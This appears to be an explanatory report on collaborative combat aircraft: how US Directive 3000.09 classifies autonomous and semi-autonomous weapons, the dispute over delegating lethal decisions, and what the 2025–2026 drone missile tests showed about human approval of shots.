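Controllers aboard a larger aircraft farther back could also direct the CCAs. They would have more room for screens and no fighter to fly, and several could divide the work. Porat and colleagues moved from studying how many drones one operator could control to studying how operators could best share missions. But controllers farther away would depend on longer radio links, and the fighter pilot beside the CCAs would have less say over what they did.

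An overloaded pilot could also hand one or two CCAs to someone else during the mission. The pilot would need time to explain what the CCAs were doing, so it would be better to hand them over before the fighting started.

Of these remedies, only more autonomy could let a pilot alone in a fighter lead a large group. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, grouping drones into teams helped ground operators because they could manage a team's behaviour instead of directing each drone. A fighter pilot managing teams this way could concentrate on choosing the task and the limits, but would find it harder to notice when one aircraft was doing something wrong.

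Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute argued that the Air Force must design for teaming from the start, which includes making sure pilots are not overwhelmed (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Cropsey wants to make mistakes in simulators before risking people in the air. Olsen and Goodrich's method of measuring fan-out, which adds vehicles until the team stops doing better, would suit such trials. Testers could also slip wrong proposals in among the right ones and count how many of the wrong ones pilots reject. If the team's results kept improving while pilots rejected fewer wrong proposals, the extra aircraft would be adding combat power but reducing the pilot's control.

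## Who may authorize a weapon

A pilot who is too busy to check a proposed shot may approve it anyway. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, revised January 2023), also allows for weapons that fire without anyone approving the individual shot.

The directive determines which weapons need an extra review before development, as Lawfare, a website on national security law, explains. It neither bans nor permits any particular kind of weapon, and it does not require a human in the loop for every shot. People often use "in the loop" as shorthand for one of the directive's categories, but the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

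### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's current *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A system that can select and engage targets itself once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can override it.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the missile. A CCA could therefore control its own route, its sensors and even the timing of a shot and still count as semi-autonomous, provided a person had decided which aircraft to attack.

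The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The crew must use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a missile takes a minute to arrive, a target flying at 300 metres per second could be 18 kilometres from where it was at launch. Unless the missile receives updates on the way, its seeker might find a different aircraft. The directive does not cover laser-guided munitions, such as the Hellfires that Apache crews fired in Afghanistan, because an operator guides them to the target.

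Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term. According to that paper, people exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it by hand. A commander who sends CCAs into an area with permission to shoot has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody sees the targets first.

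The controls must also show operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The technology must be transparent and explainable to the people responsible for it, which could be difficult for software that learned its tactics by trial and error.

### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

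Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again if they target only equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming

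The two defensive exemptions could matter a great deal for CCAs. A CCA that shot down missiles heading for its lead's F-22 would be defending a crewed aircraft. A CCA that protected itself or another CCA might qualify under the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. This exemption is broader because it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. On a generous reading, it could cover a CCA that attacks an enemy fighter before the fighter fires.

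However, the enemy fighter has a pilot, and the directive is unclear on whether a crewed aircraft counts as equipment. It probably does, because air defence batteries such as the Patriot protect bases from crewed aircraft as well as missiles, and an exemption that excluded crewed aircraft would be of limited use to them.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since added a section on notification of such waivers to the defense act for fiscal 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). No weapon had needed the review as of 2019, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether any CCA has needed it since, because the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it does not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

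The review may also slow the Air Force's plan to replace mission software quickly. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if it receives substantially different algorithms, targets or missions that go beyond the original approval. A-GRA, the common interface, could let the Air Force install a competitor's software within hours, but the Pentagon might have to approve that software twice before an armed CCA with an autonomous mode could use it in combat.

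### What changed between 2012 and 2026

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and geographic area |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft; a type of aircraft does not count |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles, but not by targeting people | Adds networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vehicles; equipment only |
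| Lost communications | An explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles | No explicit rule |
| Waivers | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception, although another section still requires a legal review |

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, and his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) describes the revision as the first major update since 2012. However, experts who spoke to Breaking Defense said the revision placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

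On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and required it to review the directive every year after that. There is no clear public sign that the department met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct them as needed, which is hard with an aircraft that has lost its data link.

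### Three ways to authorize a CCA

Suppose an F-22 pilot is leading a CCA that carries air-to-air missiles. The table applies the 2023 definitions to three situations.

| Situation | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot approves one named target | Semi-autonomous | An operator selected that target |
| The pilot authorizes attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area for ten minutes | Autonomous | Software selects the targets |
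| The link fails after the pilot has given authorization | Same as before the failure | The category depends on who selects the target, not on whether the link works |

When a pilot approves an attack on one named target, it is unclear how much the pilot has to contribute. The CCA's software may have found the aircraft, labelled it hostile and proposed the attack, leaving the pilot only to press a button. The directive's 2012 text defined "target selection" as determining that a target was to be engaged. Since 2023 the term has meant identifying a target for engagement, which is closer to what the software did. The pilot's approval probably still suffices, because the directive lets software identify possible targets as long as the operator controls the choice. But it sets no minimum for the time or evidence behind that choice, so a pilot who accepted every proposal without reading it would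 arguably meet the definition.

An attack under the ten-minute authorization would be autonomous because "any hostile aircraft" describes a class of targets rather than particular aircraft. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so the CCA might attack one that was far outside the area, and that the pilot did not know about, when the pilot gave the order. If the pilot had marked four aircraft already on the display as a group, the attack would be semi-autonomous. A fifth aircraft that joined them later would be a harder case, because the pilot selected the formation but not that aircraft.

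The directive does not forbid the ten-minute authorization, and the authorization's limits on time and area resemble what the 2023 text requires of a weapon's design. But a pilot could not decide on their own in flight to use a CCA this way, because commanders must ensure that nobody uses a weapon in an autonomous mode without the senior approval, unless an exemption applies.

Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons may have identical hardware. According to Just Security, a national security law site, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones "by doctrine and policy alone". If the same is true of a CCA, a single software setting may determine whether it needs the pilot's approval to use a weapon.

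The definitions are harder to apply when several aircraft work together. One CCA might detect an aircraft, another identify it and a third fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Otherwise each aircraft might seem to leave the important decision to somebody else.

### When the link fails after authorization

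The 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft would not, after losing its communications link, attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 revision dropped that explicit rule. Much of its effect survives in the definitions, since a weapon that selects a new target by itself is autonomous and normally needs the senior review. Still, without the explicit design limit, more is left to the approving officials.

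If the link fails once the missile is in the air, the category does not change, because the pilot has already chosen the target. If the CCA has not yet fired, both versions of the directive seem to let it attack the target the pilot approved, but by then the target may have turned for home or a friendly aircraft may have flown close to it. Under the 2023 version, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or request further input. A CCA without a link cannot request input, so it would have to stop. The directive sets no standard expiry time for an approval, so planners have to set one before take-off as part of the aircraft's lost-link behaviour.

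The CCA may also lose track of its target. After 20 seconds, a target flying at 250 metres per second could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position. If the software then attacks a similar aircraft nearby, it may have selected a new target without anyone's approval.

If the pilot had authorized attacks throughout an area, the CCA was already acting autonomously, and losing the link removes the pilot's power to stop it. This would be a particular problem for a weapon that avoided the senior review because it was operator-supervised. The directive defines such a weapon as one designed to let operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. A lawyer could argue that a CCA designed with a link for this purpose still qualifies while an enemy is jamming it. But the weapon was exempted because a person could stop it, so it would make little sense to let it continue attacking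 without that control.

### What a lead must know before a distant shot

In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had flown past the helicopters to identify them and mistook them for Iraqi ones. The helicopters' transponders, which answer radio challenges with a code, were using the wrong code for that area. Controllers on an AWACS radar aircraft had tracked the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the pilots. A lead who approves a shot by a CCA tens of kilometres away would usually have less information than those pilots did.

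The lead must first identify the aircraft reliably. A correct transponder reply is good evidence that it is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the aircraft may be civilian. Other clues include the aircraft's radar signature, where it took off, and how it is flying.

Even accurate software can make many mistakes when hostile aircraft are rare. Suppose five hostile aircraft and 50 others pass through an area, and the software recognizes 95% of the hostile ones but wrongly labels 2% of the others as hostile. On average, it will correctly label about five aircraft as hostile and wrongly label one. If a CCA attacked every aircraft labeled hostile, about one attack in six would be against the wrong aircraft. A pilot who gives a ten-minute authorization accepts those odds in advance, while one who approves each target has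 at least a chance to notice the mistake.

The lead must also know the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom forces may use their weapons. Under the status called "weapons tight", crews may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, including unidentified aircraft. "Weapons hold" restricts fire to self-defence or a direct order. A CCA's software also needs the current status, and if it changes during a flight, the lead must know that every aircraft has received the change.

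Finally, the lead needs to know where friendly aircraft are, now and along the missile's path. A friendly fighter keeping radio silence, or one whose data link has failed, may not appear on the display. If it is close to the target when the missile's seeker switches on, the missile could hit it even though the lead approved the correct target.

A flight lead with all this information may still lack the authority to approve the shot. The president and the defense secretary issue rules of engagement through regional commanders, who can keep some decisions or delegate them. The commander of an air operation might keep the authority to approve long-range shots, give it to a controller on a radar aircraft, or leave it to the flight lead. In Afghanistan, a ground commander often decided whether an Apache crew could fire.

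With CCAs, a controller farther back may have a fuller picture of the airspace, so the lead might only relay the controller's decision. This adds a radio link that an enemy can jam. If the lead is to take over when that link fails, the commander has to delegate the authority beforehand, and the cockpit display should show whose permission the CCA is acting on.

### The dispute over delegating the decision

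Air Force officials have often promised that people will decide on lethal force, as Kearns did for AFRL in 2017. After a flight in the X-62A in May 2024, Kendall told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. He has argued that the laws of war apply to people and cannot be enforced against machines, so somebody has to answer for what the software does.

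Kendall was also among the best-known advocates of delegation. In November 2023 he told The New York Times that requiring a person to make each decision could be the difference between winning and losing, because an opponent would not accept the same limit. The two statements are compatible if "oversight" includes a person setting the area and the rules and then letting the aircraft choose its targets. The public can therefore infer little from a promise of human oversight about whether a pilot will approve each shot.

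Robert Work was making the argument from competition in 2016, before the CCA program began. Some senior American leaders still hold that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) suggested that Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field thousands of cheap drones, might lead to an earlier decision on such weapons.

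Speed is a convincing reason to delegate when a missile is seconds from a crewed aircraft, and the directive already exempts such defence from the senior review. It is less convincing for long-range attacks, where a pilot may have a minute or more. Jamming is the more serious problem there, since it can prevent the pilot from approving anything. But the Air Force could let a CCA evade, withdraw or attack only the targets a pilot had already chosen. It might lose some aircraft and some chances to shoot, which would be easier to accept with uncrewed jets than crewed ones.

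Greater speed can also make mistakes harder to notice. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting could outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Human Rights Watch calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the 2023 text with Human Rights Watch, warns that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop. Both want binding international law, partly because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own policy. The clinic notes that the United States, China and Russia were among the countries that consistently resisted calls for a treaty at the diplomatic talks that began in 2014.

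Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and operation around civilians, and would require effective human supervision. It objects that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, which makes the law harder to obey and leaves life-and-death decisions to sensors and software.

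These limits would allow some uses of an autonomous CCA. A ten-minute authorization to attack military aircraft over empty ocean might meet most of the limits, if the ban on targeting people does not cover crewed aircraft. But it would fail the supervision requirement as soon as the link went down.

Opponents of binding limits can reply that an enemy might ignore them and that people also make terrible mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment using a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which his own side shot the wrong people. The example could support either view, as could the Black Hawk case. But a pilot's error usually affects one engagement, while a flaw in shared software could in one day affect every CCA that runs it. Requiring a person to approve each target would not eliminate mistakes, but it could stop one flaw from causing many wrongful attacks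 before anyone noticed.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account said the two countries should keep it "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters of an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included it.

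Companies can also try to limit how the military uses their software. According to the Arms Control Association, in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that US forces depend on. A company that supplies a CCA's mission software would therefore probably have little power to stop the Air Force from using it autonomously.

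Some members of Congress worry more about haste. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rushed rewrite of the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick an autonomous weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to restrict American bases. CCAs would be particularly vulnerable to such restrictions because those defending Taiwan would probably have to fly from Japan or the Philippines.

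In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write the directive's review process into statute while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would require a way to stop a weapon or return it to manual control, as well as records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Investigators could use those records to check whether a pilot had any real basis for approving a shot. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, would have to check that the weapons worked against a realistic enemy, but the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

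## The first air-to-air missile shots from uncrewed wingmen, 2025–2026

Four types of uncrewed jet fired air-to-air missiles in tests between late 2025 and November 2026: the two CCA prototypes, Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. Officials had long promised that a person would approve any use of weapons. The tests show how that worked in practice, although only the Australian accounts make clear where the person was.

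### The steps of a radar-guided shot

All four aircraft fired radar-guided missiles, which can hit an aircraft too far away for a pilot to see. The table gives the usual steps for a missile such as the AIM-120.

| Step | What happens | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find and track | A sensor, usually a radar, measures the target's position repeatedly to work out its speed and course | Point the sensor elsewhere or question the track |
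| Identify | People or software compare the track with known friendly aircraft and other evidence | Reject the identification |
| Authorize | Someone with the authority approves an attack | Refuse, or limit the approval |
| Launch | The aircraft moves within range, gives the missile the target's position and releases it | Withdraw approval until the missile leaves |
| Midcourse flight | The missile steers towards where the target should be, using position updates sent by radio | Change or stop the updates |
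| Final approach | The missile switches on its own small radar and homes in on the target | Almost nothing |
| Detonation | A fuze senses that the target is close and sets off the warhead | Nothing |

Suppose a CCA fires at an aircraft 60 kilometres away that is approaching at 250 metres per second, and the missile averages 1,000 metres per second. The missile reaches the aircraft after 48 seconds. If its radar switches on 15 kilometres from the target, 12 seconds before impact, a person has at most 36 seconds after launch to influence the missile.

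Stopping the targeting updates to a missile in flight does not reliably abort its attack, because the missile may still attack whatever its radar finds near the target's last predicted position.

A person directing a CCA also depends on two radio links, one to the CCA and another from the CCA to its missile. If an enemy jams only the first, the CCA can keep guiding the missile, but the person cannot intervene.

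### Kizilelma

*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Kizilelma, a jet made by the Turkish company Baykar, launched two Turkish Gökdoğan missiles in December 2025, aiming one at a real target drone. However, Baykar had already announced a hit on 30 November. The company said the test took place off Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, and that Kizilelma had tracked the target with its own radar.

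Kizilelma is therefore the only one of the four aircraft known to have supplied its own tracking data. Turkish F-16s flew with it but apparently took no part in the shot. It is unclear who gave permission to fire, though it was probably an operator in the drone's ground station.

### The Ghost Bat

The Australian test, Trial Kareela 25-4, took place on 8 December 2025 at the Woomera Test Range in South Australia. The MQ-28 fired one AIM-120 and destroyed a Phoenix Jet, an Australian-made target drone, according to Defense-Aerospace (2025). Boeing (2025) called this the first time an autonomous aircraft had completed an air-to-air engagement with an AIM-120. Turkey's Kizilelma had scored its earlier hit with a different missile.

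Two crewed aircraft took part: an E-7A Wedgetail (an airliner-sized radar and command aircraft) and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter. Militarnyi's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat UAV Carried Out its First Combat Launch* gives the following sequence, based on Boeing's account.

1. After the MQ-28 took off, an operator aboard the Wedgetail took control of it and supervised its flight.
2. The Super Hornet joined the MQ-28, then identified and tracked the target.
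3. All three aircraft received the target data.
4. The MQ-28 adjusted its position.
5. The Wedgetail gave permission, and the MQ-28 fired.

The account does not make clear which aircraft first detected the target or whether the Super Hornet's radar supplied the updates after launch. The Wedgetail, whose main job is to search large areas of sky, may have detected the target before the Super Hornet did.

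A single operator aboard a Wedgetail had practised this role in June 2025, controlling two Ghost Bats on a mission against an airborne target, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). In the live shot, the operator controlled only one drone, but the test added a real missile and a second crewed aircraft.

In the Ghost Bat trial, the fighter's crew provided the track, while someone in a much larger aircraft controlled the drone and approved the shot. The trial therefore supports using controllers farther back more than having a fighter pilot control the drone. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* nevertheless quotes Pat Conroy, Australia's defence industry minister, as saying the Ghost Bat "transforms a single fighter jet into a formidable team".

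The Australian government also had a reason to publicize a success, since it announced about A$1.4 billion in new funding for the MQ-28 the next day (Kadidal, *Australia announces new funding for MQ-28A after live-fire test*). Still, it is much harder to exaggerate the destruction of a target than the performance of software.

### The two American firings

The YFQ-44A, Anduril's CCA, fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert in California in July 2026. The identifier on the photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* suggests the launch was on 10 July. The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data.

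An Air Force spokesperson described the missile as inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). This presumably means it had a working motor but no explosive warhead, so "live fire" in the Air Force's announcement refers to the launch.

In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), Anduril vice president Mark Shushnar said that the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base and the company's Lattice software received a target track. An operator then ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired. Shushnar did not say where the operator was, but they were probably on the ground, because the first reported case of a fighter pilot commanding a CCA prototype in flight came later, in October.

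General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give more details. Because the target did not physically exist, the missile's radar could not have received an echo from it. Wilsbach may have meant that the missile was following position updates from the YFQ-44A, or that test equipment was feeding it simulated radar data. If it was following updates, the test covered midcourse guidance but not the final approach.

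The General Atomics YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November 2026, also at a digital target, over the China Lake range in the Mojave Desert. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, calls the missile "live" but does not say whether it had a warhead. Felstead (2026), in *GA-ASI and USAF launch AMRAAM from YFQ-42 weapon bay*, reports that the company announced the test on 30 November. Neither General Atomics nor the Air Force gave the exact date of the shot.

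Launching from an internal bay is harder than launching from the rail under the YFQ-44A's wing. The bay doors have to open into fast-moving air, and the missile has to get clear of the aircraft before its exhaust damages it. The aircraft also loses about 160 kilograms at once, which can shift its centre of gravity. This mattered particularly for this aircraft because an autopilot error over weight and balance had caused the crash in April. The safe release is some evidence that the revised autopilot can handle such a change.

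### Who did what

The table covers the four firings. "Not disclosed" means neither the makers nor the governments have given a clear answer in their public accounts of each test.

| | Kizilelma | MQ-28 | YFQ-44A | YFQ-42A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Hit a target drone, according to Baykar | Destroyed a target drone | No physical target | No physical target |
| Who found the target | Kizilelma, with its own radar | F/A-18F identified it; first detection not disclosed | Nobody; testers supplied a digital target | Nobody; testers supplied a digital target |
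| Who supplied the tracking data | Kizilelma | F/A-18F | Lattice received the track; its source was not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who gave permission, and from where | Not disclosed | Operator aboard the E-7A | Operator, location not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| What the software did by itself | Not disclosed | Probably the move into firing position; the rest was not disclosed | Carried out the firing order; details not disclosed | Not disclosed |
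| Who guided the missile after launch | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The last row matters because it covers the seconds when a person might still try to stop an attack. If the MQ-28 relayed updates from the Super Hornet's radar, for example, the fighter's crew could have influenced the missile after the Wedgetail's operator approved the shot.

### Safe release or teamed combat?

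Before any of its CCAs fired a missile, the Air Force flew them with inert missiles attached. These captive-carry flights check that the aircraft can bear the load, still handles properly and can exchange data with the weapon, according to the press release quoted by Breaking Defense. A launch test then shows whether the missile separates cleanly, its motor ignites and the aircraft flies on undamaged. A test of teamed combat must also show that several aircraft can share the work of finding a target, approving an attack and carrying it out.

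The YFQ-42A's shot was mainly a release test. Published accounts focus on the weapons bay and mention no crewed aircraft taking part in the attack. Trevithick (2026) reports in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that the aircraft had flown beside an F-35A and an F-15E by September, but that trials of actual teaming were still to come.

The YFQ-44A's shot is harder to classify. Shushnar said it was "more than a simple weapons release test" and called it an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike". The first claim is fair, since an operator gave an order based on a track that the software had received. "End-to-end" goes too far, because nobody had to find a real target and the missile could not hit one. Anduril did not mention a crewed aircraft, so the test showed a person ordering a drone to shoot but did not show a fighter and a drone working together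 in combat.

Kizilelma's hit tested the weapon more fully, because the missile had to home in on a real object. However, it tested one aircraft's ability to find and hit a target, with no reported division of work between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

Only the MQ-28's firing clearly tested teamed combat. Three aircraft had different jobs, and the missile destroyed a physical target. The Australian defence department called the scenario "operationally relevant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. But the test was one planned shot on a test range, and it is unclear whether the target tried to evade the missile or anyone jammed the radio links.

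### What the word "autonomous" covered

The U.S. Air Force promised in its announcement of the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". The same release quoted General Dale White as saying they could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

The statements are compatible if the person decides to attack and the software only carries it out. UK Defence Journal's *US Air Force drone fires AIM-120 in live test* interprets the arrangement this way. Boeing similarly described the MQ-28's shot as an "autonomous weapon engagement" even though someone aboard the Wedgetail had approved it. Under Directive 3000.09, such a shot would normally count as semi-autonomous because an operator chose the target.

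White's "pilot-defined parameters" could confine the aircraft to a single target or let it attack anything hostile within an area. The July test involved one target track and one order to engage, so it does not show how much freedom the Air Force would allow in combat.

The release also said that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". That may have been true over the Mojave Desert, but no radio link can guarantee it under enemy jamming.

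### What a scripted test leaves out

The Australian and Anduril firings are good evidence that a person can keep an uncrewed aircraft from firing its missile until they order the shot, at least while the data link works. They are much weaker evidence that the person's judgment would prevent a mistake, because everyone involved knew beforehand which object was the target, and planners normally keep other aircraft well clear of a live shot. The operator could have stopped the test for safety reasons but had little cause to doubt the target's identity.

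The tests are also weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single test, and governments and companies have more reason to announce a hit than a miss. The Air Force withheld most details of its firings, so outsiders cannot compare the missiles' flight paths with the engineers' predictions.

Testing a shot that should not happen would reveal more. Testers could make the target turn out to be friendly after the operator has approved the attack, then measure whether the operator notices and whether the order to stop arrives in time. They could also cut the link to the aircraft after approval but before launch, to see whether it fires anyway. Digital targets suit these tests because testers can add simulated airliners and friendly fighters without endangering anyone. No public account of the four firings mentions a refused or cancelled shot.
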